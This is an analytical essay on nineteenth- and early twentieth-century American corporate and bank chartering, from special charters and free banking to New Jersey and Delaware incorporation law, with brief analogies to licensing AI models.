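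Lamoreaux and Wallis therefore give most of the credit to the constitutional bans on special charters. Indiana went furthest, with a constitution in 1851 that banned special charters along with seventeen other categories of private and local bills, and required all laws to be "general and of uniform operation throughout the state". In the year before voters ratified it, the legislature passed 550 acts, according to Lamoreaux and Wallis's summary for the Cato Institute. About half concerned particular local governments, and nearly 40 percent helped particular people or organizations, for example by granting a divorce or a corporate charter.

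Most states took longer, and many left an exception. New York's constitution, as 50 Constitutions reproduces it, prohibited special charters except for municipal purposes and where, "in the judgment of the legislature", general laws could not achieve a company's aims. Maryland used almost the same words in 1851. Legislatures decided when the exception applied, so it could have defeated the rule, but it seems to have done little harm in the long run. The legal scholar Susan Pace Hamill counted 8,075 special incorporations in roughly the quarter-century after 1875. Many were for railways or telegraphs, which needed the power to take land, or for banks that did not fit the capital limits in the general law. Wallis reviewed her list and judged that at most 34 conveyed extraordinary privileges. By then politicians had come to regard special favours as improper, which may have restrained them more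 than the constitutional wording did.

Lamoreaux and Wallis test the effect of a ban on special charters by comparing Ohio, which had one from 1851, with New Jersey, which adopted one in 1875. In the decade after the Civil War, New Jersey companies could use general laws, but more of them chose special charters. Ohio created about 2.2 times as many corporations as New Jersey in that decade and only 1.5 times as many in the 1880s, while the numbers rose quickly in both states. The narrowing gap is consistent with the ban having opened incorporation to more companies. But Ohio was much larger, so its early lead proves little, and New Jersey's industry might have caught up anyway. New Jersey also began to loosen its corporate law at the end of the 1880s. The Pennsylvania figures on the use of the 1849 act are stronger evidence because they show what companies did when they had both options.

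Politicians sometimes brought in these bans to protect their party rather than to clean up government. In Pennsylvania private and local bills kept increasing after 1851, and the annual volume of laws grew from about 800 pages in the 1850s to more than 1,600 in the late 1860s. *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties* (Lamoreaux and Wallis, 2025) shows that Republican bosses led the campaign for the constitution of 1874, which ended the practice. Individual legislators had been using private bills to build local followings, and these factions threatened to break up the party. In 1868 the Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats in the lower house and still needed 26 ballots to elect a speaker. Van Buren had used scarce bank charters to hold his party together, but the Pennsylvania bosses found that thousands of small favours were dividing theirs. They gave up the favours and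 kept control of the state for decades.

### Charters as contracts

A special charter also limited what the state could do afterwards. In 1804 Virginia chartered a company to improve navigation on the James River and let it charge tolls. After many complaints, the legislature exempted small boats over the company's objection. The Supreme Court made such changes much harder in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), a case that arose when New Hampshire tried to change the membership of the college's governing board. The Court held that a corporate charter was a contract, which the federal constitution forbids states to impair.

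States got around the ruling by reserving the right to change the terms of charters. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1838 required every bank charter to include a clause letting the legislature "alter, revoke, or annul" the charter if it harmed the public. The constitutions of New York and Ohio applied a similar rule to corporations in general, whether formed by a special act or under a general law. The Supreme Court also helped the states in 1837, when it let Massachusetts charter a second bridge beside the Charles River Bridge because the first company's charter did not expressly promise a monopoly. An express promise, like the one in the Camden and Amboy's charter, would have bound the state.

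Lamoreaux and Wallis argue in the Cato Institute summary that governments had little ability to regulate corporations while each charter was a separate political deal, and that modern regulation became possible only under general laws. Politics was probably a greater obstacle than the *Dartmouth College* ruling, which they say in the 2016 draft had little effect on the states' powers. A legislature that had granted hundreds of charters on different terms would have had to amend them separately, and each company could call on the friends who had obtained its charter. Under a general law, one amendment could apply to every company.

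The states' later actions fit this account. Pennsylvania's general law of 1874 limited companies' capital, debts and landholdings, and let small shareholders pool all their votes behind one candidate for the board. Many states set up commissions to control railroad rates, and later passed antitrust laws. But railroads were also becoming far more powerful, so demand for regulation would have grown under any system of chartering. Massachusetts had also regulated its banks uniformly, through its act of 1829, while still chartering them one at a time.

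The Massachusetts method would be useful for approving AI models case by case. An authority that had approved fifty models on separate terms might have to reopen all fifty decisions to tighten a security rule, unless each approval stated that later general rules would apply.

### Corruption and competition between states

Wallis and Lamoreaux explain the spread of general laws mainly as a reaction to systematic corruption like the Albany Regency's. Cohn (2010), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters*, adds competition between states. In Cohn's model, the states hurt most by the financial crisis adopted general incorporation first, to satisfy voters angry about corruption. Competing states then adopted it too, because they feared that businesses would leave for places where it was easier to incorporate, and this put pressure on the next group of states. Both accounts begin with corruption,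 but they differ on why states with healthier finances joined in.

The order of adoption gives Cohn's model only mixed support. Louisiana and Illinois had defaulted, and they passed general laws for manufacturers fairly early, in 1848 and 1849. But Georgia and Missouri, which had small debts and had not defaulted, passed theirs in 1847 and 1849, while Indiana and Maryland, which had defaulted, waited until 1852.

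Companies also could not easily choose which state's law to incorporate under, because before the Civil War they generally had to incorporate where they operated. Their owners could escape a bad law only by moving the business or investing elsewhere. Hilt thinks the threat of losing businesses and investment was greatest for small states with large neighbours, and that these states may have responded by granting special charters freely. If so, competition would have delayed general laws. In his sample of 29 states, those with a small area were indeed less likely to adopt a general law, whatever their population. But he points out that a small area also made it cheaper to travel to the capital and ask for a charter, which would have reduced the need for a general law even without competition.

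Lamoreaux and Wallis reject competition as an important cause. In the 2016 draft they say that historians have projected it back from the end of the century, when states did compete to attract incorporations. In their view, states in the 1840s copied each other because they had similar problems, and rivalry drove policy in only one important case, the canal boom. They may slightly overstate this, because politicians did worry that people would leave. Governor Ford of Illinois wrote that heavy taxes to repay the debt "would have depopulated the country". But he was talking about taxpayers, and there is much less evidence that legislators feared losing companies over incorporation rules.

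The argument that states changed the rules because of corruption rests on what people said at the time. An Indiana delegate complained that "corporations and combinations of wealthy men" had used their influence to get special privileges, and the convention approved the ban on private and local laws by 91 votes to 16. Such speeches are better evidence than any yet offered for competition as the cause, although politicians have obvious reasons to denounce corruption whatever their motives.

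New Jersey fits neither explanation well. It had no debt in 1841, yet it rewrote its constitution in 1844, before any of the defaulting states had replaced theirs. It then kept its shares in the Camden and Amboy Railroad and continued granting special charters for another thirty years.

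## Free banks and national banks under general charters

New York's Free Banking Act of 1838 ended the legislature's control over who could open a bank. By 1860 eighteen states had passed such laws, although few or no banks used them in about half of those states. The historian Bray Hammond thought that becoming a banker in New York was now almost as easy as becoming a bricklayer. *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York* (Bodenhorn 2004) quotes him and asks how much the law really changed. Because legislators no longer judged whether a founder was honest or competent, the states instead required every bank to back all its notes with bonds.

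### How bonds backed a note

The founders of a free bank raised a minimum amount of capital, filed a certificate, and bought government bonds, which they deposited with a state officer. The officer gave them printed notes in return, up to the value of the bonds or slightly less. The bank lent the notes to its customers. It also kept the interest on the bonds, as long as it paid coin to anyone who brought in a note.

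If the bank refused, the noteholder could complain to the officer. In New York the bank then had ten days to pay. If it did not, the officer sold its bonds, which backed its notes but not its deposits, and divided the proceeds among all the noteholders. Dwyer (1996), in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*, writes that a bank whose bonds fell in price had to deposit more bonds or withdraw some notes, or the state would close it. Banks sent in regular reports, which officials published in newspapers and could check by inspecting the books.

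These rules could cause a bank to fail even if it obeyed all of them. The first column below shows a balance sheet from Dwyer, with two kinds of loans combined. The second shows the same bank after its bonds lose 30 percent of their value.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds held by the state | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Loans | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Coin | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total assets** | **$100,000** | **$85,000** |
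| Notes in circulation | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Owners' capital | $50,000 | $35,000 |

The bank still has $85,000 to cover $50,000 of notes, so with enough time it could pay everyone. But it must make up a $15,000 shortfall at once. If it spends all its coin on buying back notes, it is still $10,000 short and can't pay the next person at the counter. The rest of its money is on loan to borrowers who probably can't repay early, especially in a slump. If it does nothing, the officer sells the bonds for $35,000 and the noteholders get 70 cents on the dollar. They can sue for the rest, and shareholders often had to contribute up to as much again as they had originally subscribed. If other banks hold the same bonds, they will be selling too, and the price may drop further.

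### Michigan and New York

Michigan passed the first free banking law in March 1837, copying a bill that New York had debated. The state had nine banks in January 1837, forty by February 1838, and nine again by September 1839.

The Michigan law let founders deposit mortgages on land in the state or, at first, the personal guarantees of residents, rather than requiring government bonds. *The Free Banking Era* (Rockoff 1974) describes how a founder could mortgage worthless land, have friends certify that it was valuable, and exchange the mortgage for notes. In June 1837, during a national panic, the legislature let banks stop redeeming their notes in coin. It did not exclude new banks from this relief until December, so for six months a founder could issue notes that he did not have to redeem.

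Supervision failed as well. Founders filed their papers with county officials and did not have to tell the state's bank commissioners, so the commissioners travelled around looking for banks that had opened without their knowledge. At the Jackson County Bank, a teller showed them nine boxes that supposedly held $1,000 each. He opened one, which was full of silver half dollars. The commissioners checked the other eight and found a layer of silver on top of lead and nails or, in one box, broken window glass.

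Dwyer puts the noteholders' losses at 30 to 60 percent of the notes' face value. The range is wide because a fire destroyed the commissioners' records. Rolnick and Weber suspect the losses were smaller in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (1983). They found a January 1839 report in which the commissioners expected all but two of more than twenty banks in liquidation to cover their notes. The commissioners were probably too optimistic, since banks were redeeming notes at about 39 cents on the dollar later that year.

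New York also began badly. It accepted the bonds of other states, and until 1840 it counted bonds at face value even when they sold for less. In 1842 noteholders lost 4 percent of the value of all free bank notes, and 42 percent on the notes of banks that failed. By then the legislature had required officials to count each bond at its face value or its market price, whichever was lower. After 1848 the annual loss on all notes stayed below 0.1 percent. Dwyer compares this loss with what people would have lost by mislaying their notes.

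Rockoff also cites Michigan's second free banking law as evidence that the bond rule, not frontier life, caused the state's earlier disaster. The 1857 law set much stricter rules on what banks could deposit, and the frauds did not recur. But this is weak evidence, because his own table shows little or no banking under that law. New York's improvement is better evidence, because hundreds of banks operated there after the change.

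### Fraud or falling bond prices

People called the worst free banks "wildcat" banks, supposedly because their founders put them where only wildcats lived, so that few noteholders would come to redeem their notes for coin. Rockoff explained that such a bank would be profitable if the state counted bonds at face value when they sold for less. A founder who bought $100 of bonds for $90 would receive $100 in notes, and he could spend the notes, abandon the bank, and keep the $10 difference.

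In 1858 Minnesota let banks back their notes by depositing state bonds issued to help railroads. The bonds became almost worthless after a court ruling and newspaper calls for the state to repudiate them. The officer in charge had the power to mark them down, but that might have looked like a repudiation of the state's debt, so he accepted them at 95 percent of par. Nine of the state's sixteen free banks failed, and holders of their notes lost about 70 cents on the dollar.

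Rolnick and Weber tested the wildcat story against records from New York, Wisconsin, Indiana and Minnesota. Of 709 free banks, 339 had closed by 1863, but many of these paid their noteholders in full. Of the 678 banks with usable records, only 104, or 15 percent, paid noteholders less than face value. Their best estimate is that noteholders in the four states lost a total of $1.6 million.

*A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures* (1982) blamed most failures on falling bond prices. *Illinois Free Banking Experience* (Economopoulos, 1988) reports that the earlier paper could date 96 of the 104 failures, and that 76 of those came when bond prices were dropping. Only eleven fitted the fraud explanation alone. Dwyer adds that later research found only one case, New York before 1840, where a state counted bonds at par when they sold for less. Minnesota seems to be an exception, but it had very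 few banks. Fraud therefore explains Michigan and perhaps Minnesota, and falling bond prices explain most of the rest.

The four-state sample leaves out Illinois, which makes free banking look safer than it was. Adding Illinois raises the failure rate from 15 to 24 percent. Jaremski (2010), in *Free Bank Failures*, used balance sheets from nearly every bank of the period and found that almost 30 percent of 872 free banks failed. Rockoff calculated that noteholders in all the free banking states had lost about $1.9 million by 1860, less than they would have lost from 2 percent inflation in that one year. That total excludes 1861, when Illinois alone lost nearly twice as much.

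### Illinois in 1861

Only two Illinois free banks had failed before 1861. But in February 1857 the state's bank commissioners were already worried about Missouri bonds, which backed more than two-thirds of all Illinois notes. They feared that Missouri would borrow more and drive down the price of its bonds. The Illinois legislature responded by requiring a 10 percent margin, so that $100 of bonds would usually support $90 of notes. It did not require banks to hold a wider range of bonds.

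Prices of southern and border state bonds were already falling when Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, and prices collapsed that week. Of the Illinois banks that left the market from 1861 to 1863, 89 failed and only four paid in full. Economopoulos estimates that holders of the failed banks' notes lost up to 33 cents on the dollar, or $3.5 million in all. About three-quarters of the state's failed banks had lasted at least a year and a third had lasted more than three, so most were not set up for a quick fraud.

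Dwyer suggests that the rule that had solved New York's problem encouraged banks in Illinois and Wisconsin to buy southern bonds. If a safe bond with a par value of $100 sold for $110, a bank could still get only $100 in notes for it, so the extra $10 supported no lending. A riskier bond selling near par tied up less money. Under special charters, legislators had made many separate mistakes about individual banks, but this one mistaken condition weakened a whole state's banks at once. Similarly, if a licensing law made every AI developer rely on the same safety test, a danger that the test missed could go undetected at every firm.

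Some banks under the shared rule were more fragile than others. Jaremski agrees that the bond requirement was the underlying problem, but finds that a bank could have avoided failure by making more varied loans and issuing fewer notes. *Bank failures in banking panics* reports that the riskiness of a bank's portfolio before a panic helps predict whether the bank failed and how much its noteholders lost.

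Noteholders could not always tell strong banks from weak ones. After Ohio banned small notes from other states in 1854, Indiana's notes came back for redemption, and by December almost 90 percent of Indiana's free banks had notes trading in New York at a discount of 25 percent or more. Yet the average loss on notes of banks known to have failed was 12 percent, so buyers were marking down sound banks along with bad ones. *Banking Instability and Regulation in the U.S. Free Banking Era* (Rolnick and Weber 1985) argues that trouble at one free bank did not spread to others, because the law gave the public enough information about each, but the Indiana figures make this hard to accept in full.

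Relaxing the rules in an emergency seems to have helped. Wisconsin's banks also held southern bonds. In 1861 they jointly stopped redeeming their notes in coin, and the legislature suspended the penalty for doing so. About 47 percent of Wisconsin's banks closed, compared with 87 percent in Illinois. Dwyer attributes much of the difference to the suspension, and estimates that it also cut noteholders' losses by about 20 percentage points.

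### More banks, but not more capital

Economists have disagreed about whether free banking let in more banks. Kenneth Ng found that the growth of bank assets in states with free banking did not outpace regional or national trends. An earlier study by Bodenhorn found that free banking had little effect on entry in six cities. Andrew Economopoulos and Heather O'Neill, studying ten states, found that banking responded more readily to economic conditions where entry was free.

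Bodenhorn suspected that these studies were measuring different things. He collected county figures for New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania during two booms, 1830 to 1837 and 1850 to 1857, and counted new banks separately from new bank capital. Only New York had really changed its policy between the booms, so he used the other two states as a comparison. He allowed for differences in population, earlier growth, canals and other signs of business.

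In the 1830s, New York counties gained only about a fifth to a quarter as many new banks as similar counties in Massachusetts, where the legislature granted charters freely. In the 1850s, they gained 1.2 to 1.5 times as many. Pennsylvania, which kept special charters until 1860, gained far fewer new banks than Massachusetts in both periods. This is good evidence that New York's 1838 Act opened entry, although it comes from one state's reform.

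In the 1850s, bank capital per person grew by $6 to $7 less in a New York county than in a comparable Massachusetts one. Bodenhorn blames the bond requirement, citing 1850 calculations by Alexander Johnson, a New York banker. An investor could buy government bonds and earn 5 to 6 percent. A free bank could charge borrowers no more than 7 percent, and running it cost 2 to 3 percent, so a bank that depended on its notes was hardly worth running. The older chartered banks could issue notes worth twice their capital without buying bonds. Outside New York City and Albany, they lent $1.80 for each dollar of capital in 1849, while free banks lent $1.18, so New York's safer notes meant less credit for borrowers.

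The bond rule in Massachusetts's 1851 law was so strict that nobody used the law for years. Officials accepted only bonds issued by New England states and Massachusetts towns, and they counted the state bonds at no more than par, although these sold well above it. Bankers kept asking the legislature for special charters instead.

### National banks and their examiners

Congress adopted the same design during the Civil War. Rockoff calls the result "a sort of national free banking act". The National Currency Act of 1863 created national banks, and the National Bank Act of 1864 replaced it with fuller rules. Any five people could form a bank with at least $200,000 in capital in a city of more than 50,000 people, or $100,000 elsewhere. The Treasury secretary could allow $50,000 in towns of up to 6,000. A bank needed half its capital paid in before opening. In 1865 Congress also passed a tax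 on state bank notes, which drove them out of circulation.

National banks could deposit only federal bonds, and could issue notes for up to 90 percent of the bonds' par or market value, whichever was lower. If a bank failed, the Treasury paid its noteholders in full and recovered what it could from the bank, so noteholders no longer stood to lose money when bond prices fell.

The 1864 Act also required banks to hold reserves, which most free banking laws had left to the bankers. In the larger cities it named, a bank had to hold cash equal to 25 percent of its notes and deposits. Elsewhere the requirement was 15 percent, so a country bank with $100,000 in notes and deposits needed $15,000. But it could keep $9,000 of that on deposit at a bank in one of the named cities, and most of those banks could in turn keep half their reserves in New York. When country banks all needed cash, they called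 on the same few New York banks. This was another general rule that gave many banks the same weakness, and it made the panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907 worse.

A national bank charter was fairly easy to get, but keeping it meant years of inspection under the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury official who supervised the system. Michigan's commissioners had not even known where the banks were, but the Comptroller could send an examiner into any national bank as often as he thought necessary, and the examiner could question its officers under oath. Banks also sent him regular reports, at first for dates they knew in advance. In 1869 Congress let him ask for figures from a past day of his choosing, so that banks could not borrow coin just before the count. If a bank let its reserves run short and did not restore them within thirty days of a warning, he could close it with the Treasury secretary's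 agreement.

Examination did not make banks safe for depositors. *Bank Failures* (2026) finds that creditors of failed American banks historically recovered an average of 75 percent of what the banks owed them. The examiners who investigated these failures mostly blamed bad assets, economic conditions and poor governance. These figures don't measure how many other banks examiners saved by catching problems early.

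### The Comptroller's discretion over charters

The 1864 Act gave the Comptroller little room to refuse applicants. He checked that they had met the conditions, and could withhold permission if he suspected they had formed the bank for an improper purpose. The main obstacle at first was a $300 million limit on the total notes of all national banks. Banks in the Northeast took most of the quota, so a group in the South could meet every condition and still get no notes to issue. Congress abolished the limit in 1875.

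The capital requirement also kept banks out of small towns. In 1900 Congress lowered the minimum to $25,000 for towns of 3,000 people or fewer, and the number of national banks nearly doubled over the next ten years. The economy was growing too, but many of the new banks would have been too small to qualify under the old rule.

Officials gained more discretion over new banks after thousands of banks failed in the 1920s and early 1930s. The Banking Act of 1935 required the Comptroller to certify, before a new national bank could get federal deposit insurance, that he had considered its likely earnings, the character of its managers, and the "convenience and needs of the community". Officials had to use judgment to decide whether a town needed another bank, because no published list of requirements could settle it. Far fewer banks opened in the following decades than before the 1920s, although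 memories of the Depression would have discouraged founders under any rules.

In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a group had applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, and the Comptroller had turned them down because he was not convinced that the town needed one. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to give them a formal hearing, and that judges should ask only whether his decision was arbitrary on the record before him.

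## New Jersey, Delaware and the loosening of general corporation laws

Examiners supervised national banks for as long as the banks stayed in business, but manufacturers that incorporated under a state's general law usually had no examiners, so the state controlled them mainly through the terms of the law. Most states dropped the strictest of those terms between 1890 and 1930, largely because companies could choose where to incorporate.

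### What the old limits did

*Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), from a Supreme Court case about chain stores, lists the old limits on corporations. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. Massachusetts capped a manufacturer's capital at $500,000 until 1871 and at $1 million until 1899. Like New York's act of 1811, most general corporation laws before 1875 covered only listed kinds of business and limited companies to a fixed term, usually 20, 30 or 50 years. A company normally could not own shares in another.

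These limits gave the state leverage over companies that already had charters. A company that outgrew its cap had to persuade the legislature to raise it, and one whose term was running out needed a renewal. Hilt reads many of the early rules, including the limits on duration, as attempts to secure this kind of leverage. The rule on shares blocked an easy way to form a monopoly, in which a new company buys control of several competitors and sets one price for all of them.

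A corporation had only the powers that the law gave it, and if it exceeded them, the state's attorney general could ask a court to dissolve it. Ohio's attorney general nearly dissolved Standard Oil this way, according to *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation* (Hutchison, 2017). The company then reorganized under a New Jersey holding company, a company that exists mainly to own shares in others.

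The state needed no expert staff to apply a cap on capital, because the figure was in the company's certificate. But the cap was a rough proxy for danger, like a compute threshold for AI models. It did not measure how a company treated its workers or customers.

### How New Jersey taxed other states' companies

By the 1880s a company's founders could incorporate it in any state, regardless of where it operated. Suppose that in 1889 a New York manufacturer wants $8 million of capital, but New York allows only $5 million. Its founders incorporate in New Jersey and keep their factory and offices in New York. Wherever the company does business, courts will apply New Jersey law to its internal affairs, such as the rights of its managers and shareholders.

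New York can refuse to let the company do purely local business. But the federal Constitution stops New York from obstructing trade between states, and New York might lose the factory if it refused, so it admits the company. New Jersey collects an incorporation fee and a yearly tax of at most 0.1 percent of paid-in capital, which here is no more than $8,000. Most of the customers and competitors whom the company might harm live outside New Jersey and can't vote there.

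In 1890 James Dill, a Wall Street lawyer who lived in New Jersey, proposed to Governor Leon Abbett that the state loosen its corporation law further. Dill wanted an easier way to organize his clients' businesses, and Abbett wanted revenue. New Jersey had already passed acts in 1888 and 1889 that let some companies own shares in others. Yablon, in *The historical race competition for corporate charters*, links the 1889 act to the incorporation of the big industrial combinations known as trusts. Hutchison thinks that act covered only mining and manufacturing, and gives more weight to an act of 1893, the first that clearly let a New Jersey company buy shares in companies in any industry or state.

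A commission under Dill rewrote New Jersey's whole corporation law in 1896. A company could now exist forever, merge with others, and pursue any lawful business except banking, insurance and railways. A railway company could still incorporate under the law if its lines ran wholly outside the state, which suggests that legislators were more careful about businesses their voters depended on.

Some legislators probably did not understand what they were allowing. Jerneck (2015), in *Taxing Conditions*, argues that opponents of monopoly in 1888 were thinking about cartels, in which separate companies agree on prices, and did not realize that a holding company could achieve the same thing. Others stood to gain. Abbett owned shares in the Corporation Trust Company of New Jersey, which Dill had founded to help businesses incorporate there. Unlike the legislators who had taken shares in the banks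 they chartered, he could profit from a law open to everyone.

The law attracted many incorporations. About half of all American industrial consolidations between 1895 and 1904 incorporated in New Jersey, and by 1904 the seven largest trusts were all there, including Standard Oil and United States Steel. The state's revenue from corporate taxes rose from less than $1 million in 1895 to nearly $3 million in 1905. The governor told the legislature in 1904 that companies paid the incorporation fee only once but owed the tax every year.

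Hutchison writes that Abbett needed the money to close a budget deficit, while Jerneck denies that New Jersey had a fiscal crisis. Even without a crisis, the state had a reason to want the revenue. Governors of both parties had long praised taxes on corporations for sparing voters a direct tax on property.

### Why New Jersey tightened its law in 1913

Between 1897 and 1910, New Jersey legislators introduced seven bills to restrict the 1896 law, and all of them failed. In 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, the state passed a group of laws, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, that targeted monopolies and took away most of a company's freedom to buy shares in other companies.

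Jerneck attributes the change to the state's finances. New Jersey reassessed railway property in 1906, and from 1908 railways were again its largest source of revenue, so legislators could offend other corporations without putting that revenue at risk. He compares 20 attempts since the 1850s to change corporate law against the interests of established companies. Five were made while the existing law supplied the state's largest source of revenue, and all five failed. Eight of the other fifteen succeeded.

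This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the eight successes were parts of the 1913 package. Jerneck also plays down the role of party, though by his own count six of eleven such bills passed under Democratic majorities, compared with two of nine at other times. Wilson was a Democrat who had campaigned against the trusts, so politics and revenue both favoured reform in 1913, and the figures can't separate their effects. Revenue does help explain the earlier failures, since some of those bills failed under Democratic majorities too.

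The reform did little to restrain large companies, because new ones could incorporate in Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years but did not recover its position. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) links Delaware's rise to changes in New Jersey's economic structure. This is broadly consistent with Jerneck's view that New Jersey had come to need charter revenue less.

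### Delaware and the states that gave way

Delaware was late to adopt general incorporation. Its 1897 constitution abolished special charters and prepared the way for a general law, as Hanrahan (2021) describes in *A Home for Corporations*. A first bill failed in 1898. The law passed in 1899 nearly copied New Jersey's, but with lower fees and taxes and looser rules on stock sales and meeting locations.

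The new constitution had also required one vote per share in elections of directors. According to Delaware Lawyer (2021), the legislature removed this rule in 1903 because a court had found that a statute allowing shares with different voting powers violated it. Delaware revised its corporation law about every other year from 1901 and has revised it nearly every year since 1967, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Compilation of Legislation regarding the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2024). A legislature can evidently keep a general law up to date if it has a reason to please the companies that use it.

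New York resisted briefly, but removed its cap on capital in 1890, after companies had begun to leave for New Jersey. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on the New Jersey act, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. Competition from New Jersey's general law had led New York to return to chartering a company individually. New York loosened its own general law again later that year and in 1901.

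Massachusetts followed in 1903, after a complaint in a state report that Massachusetts businesses were using other states' laws to the state's detriment. Other states kept their limits longer, Pennsylvania until 1905, Michigan until 1921 and Missouri until 1927. Vermont allowed larger companies from 1911, but none could have more than $10 million in capital if a state supreme court judge thought it would tend to create a monopoly. This brought judgments about individual companies back into a general law. Many legislatures also tried to restrain big business through antitrust laws. Jerneck counts 22 states that let companies own shares in others between 1889 and 1915, and 24 that passed antitrust laws.

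### Brandeis's complaint

In 1931 Florida put a yearly licence fee on shops. The owner of a single shop paid $5, but a chain with branches in several counties paid $50 for each shop beyond the seventy-fifth. In *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted higher fees for larger chains but struck down the extra charge for operating in more than one county, which it found arbitrary. Brandeis dissented from that part, arguing that doing local business as a corporation was a privilege that a state could refuse or sell at whatever price it chose.

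He then told the history of corporation laws to show why Florida might want to use that power. Small states had removed their safeguards to earn fees, he wrote, and the industrial states had followed because their own restrictions no longer worked. He described the race among the states as "one not of diligence but of laxity". By his time some 200 corporations controlled about a quarter of the national wealth, and he called this a "Frankenstein monster" that the states had created.

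Brandeis has good evidence that the large states loosened their laws to avoid losing companies. The New York and Massachusetts officials he quotes complained about such losses and did not claim that the old limits had been mistaken. His claim that loose laws created the giant corporations is harder to establish. Standard Oil dominated its industry before New Jersey passed its holding company acts, and railways and mass production would have favoured large firms under any law. The acts made merging much easier but probably did not create the demand for mergers.

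### Cary, Winter and the value of a Delaware charter

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), revived Brandeis's argument in a narrower form. Managers usually decide where a company incorporates, and Cary thought Delaware's legislature and courts therefore favoured them over shareholders to protect the state's income from charters. He wanted federal minimum standards to stop this "race for the bottom".

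Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would notice. If two companies could each earn $10 a share, but the law of one company's state let its managers divert $1 of that to themselves, investors would pay about 10 percent less for its shares. The company would find it harder to raise money, and an outsider could profit by buying it cheaply and replacing the managers. Managers therefore have reason to choose a state whose law investors trust, and states will compete to offer such laws.

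The dispute is over how strongly share prices discipline managers. Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1992 that competition among states might produce good rules on routine matters but bad ones where managers have a lot at stake, such as defences against takeovers. A manager may accept a lower share price to avoid losing his job in a hostile takeover.

Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere, and were more likely to receive takeover bids. This supports Winter's view, although better companies may have preferred Delaware. Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that the advantage existed only among smaller firms in the 1990s and disappeared after 1996. Other scholars doubt that states still compete for incorporations. As Hutchison notes, Delaware has had an effective monopoly on out-of-state incorporation for decades,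 and most companies choose between Delaware and their home state.

None of this addresses Brandeis's worries about workers, small traders and democratic government. Winter could be right about share values even if the public loses, because a law that helps competitors merge and raise prices could be excellent for shareholders.

### Federal charters and licences

A federal law could have ended the competition between states. In September 1899 politicians, professors, businessmen and union leaders met at the Chicago Conference on Trusts, and most favoured some federal control of corporations. William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1896, proposed requiring a federal licence for every corporation that traded across state lines.

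Bryan's licence had three conditions: a company had to disclose how it ran its business, hold no monopoly, and issue no "watered" stock, meaning shares with a total face value above what its assets were worth. Critics of watered stock worried mostly about prices. A company with $4 million of assets and $10 million of shares would need $600,000 a year to pay a customary 6 percent dividend, instead of the $240,000 it would need if its shares matched its assets, and critics expected it to get the difference from its customers.

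Bryan's plan was general licensing in form, but in practice it would have given federal officials considerable discretion over the largest companies. Officials could check disclosures against a list, but deciding whether a company had a monopoly would often take judgment.

John D. Rockefeller and John Archbold of Standard Oil also wanted a federal corporation law, but for the opposite reasons to Bryan's. Archbold complained to a federal commission about the differences between state laws. Many executives hoped a federal law would override hostile state laws, and some wanted a procedure through which the government could approve a combination and protect it from antitrust suits.

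Two presidents and both major parties supported federal chartering in some form, yet Congress never passed it. The historian Melvin Urofsky thought reformers had agreed on broad goals but not on details. Hutchison argues more persuasively that they never agreed on the goals. Bryan and Rockefeller could both endorse the idea of a federal charter, but not the same terms. Bryan wanted to replace New Jersey's law because it was too loose, while Rockefeller wanted to replace laws like Ohio's because they were too strict.

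Under the Hepburn bill of 1908, companies could have registered with a federal bureau, opened their affairs to it and submitted their contracts for review. If officials raised no objection within thirty days, a company would have gained substantial protection from prosecution. Small manufacturers feared that large rivals would use the procedure to legalize their combinations, and the bill died in committee. President Taft's 1910 proposal for an optional federal charter also failed.

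### Oversight after incorporation

Public oversight moved to laws that regulated companies' conduct, wherever they had incorporated. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited monopolization and agreements in restraint of trade. In 1904 the Supreme Court used it to break up Northern Securities, a New Jersey company formed to hold the shares of two competing railways. The company's charter allowed it to own the shares, but this was no defence under federal law. In 1911 the Court also ordered the dissolution of Standard Oil's New Jersey holding company.

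The Clayton Act of 1914 brought back part of the old restriction on companies owning shares in other companies. A company could buy shares in another unless the purchase might substantially lessen competition. This test was better targeted than a complete ban but harder to apply, since someone had to study the market in each case. The same year, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission to investigate unfair methods of competition.

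Railways and utilities got their own regulators. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 and in 1906 gave it power to set maximum railway rates. Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions broad authority over utilities in 1907. These commissions had specialist staff and could revise a company's rates years after it had started business. General incorporation laws had never given filing clerks that power.

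Governments have regulated share sales both by case-by-case approval and by general rules. Kansas passed a law in 1911 that let its bank commissioner bar a company from selling shares if he thought its plans were unfair to investors. The federal Securities Act of 1933 relied on disclosure instead, so a company could sell a risky share if it told the truth about the risk. Henry Rogers, another Standard Oil executive, had recommended much the same approach in 1899.

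General incorporation did not by itself end public control of companies. Massachusetts kept its cap on capital for nearly half a century after passing its first general law for manufacturers, and gave it up only when businesses could easily incorporate elsewhere. But once such limits were gone, the public could learn almost nothing from a charter about whether a company was safe or honest. The controls that replaced them were often more expert and better targeted, but they took decades to build, and antitrust cases usually began after a combination had formed. Little had replaced the old limits when they were failing during the merger wave of 1895 to 1904.

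Which state issued a charter mattered as much as whether the charter was special or general. New Jersey could loosen the rules for the whole country because it issued the charters while other states bore most of the consequences. An AI law that applies to any developer offering models in the jurisdiction is less exposed to this problem than one that applies only to developers incorporated there.

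## Drug approvals and wetland permits

Two modern American permit systems fall between special charters, which legislators granted without a written standard, and registration under a general law, where officials only checked a company's paperwork. The FDA decides on each medicine separately, but the law sets out what a company has to prove. Under the Clean Water Act, a landowner who wants to fill a wetland needs an individual decision for some projects and can rely on a general permit for others.

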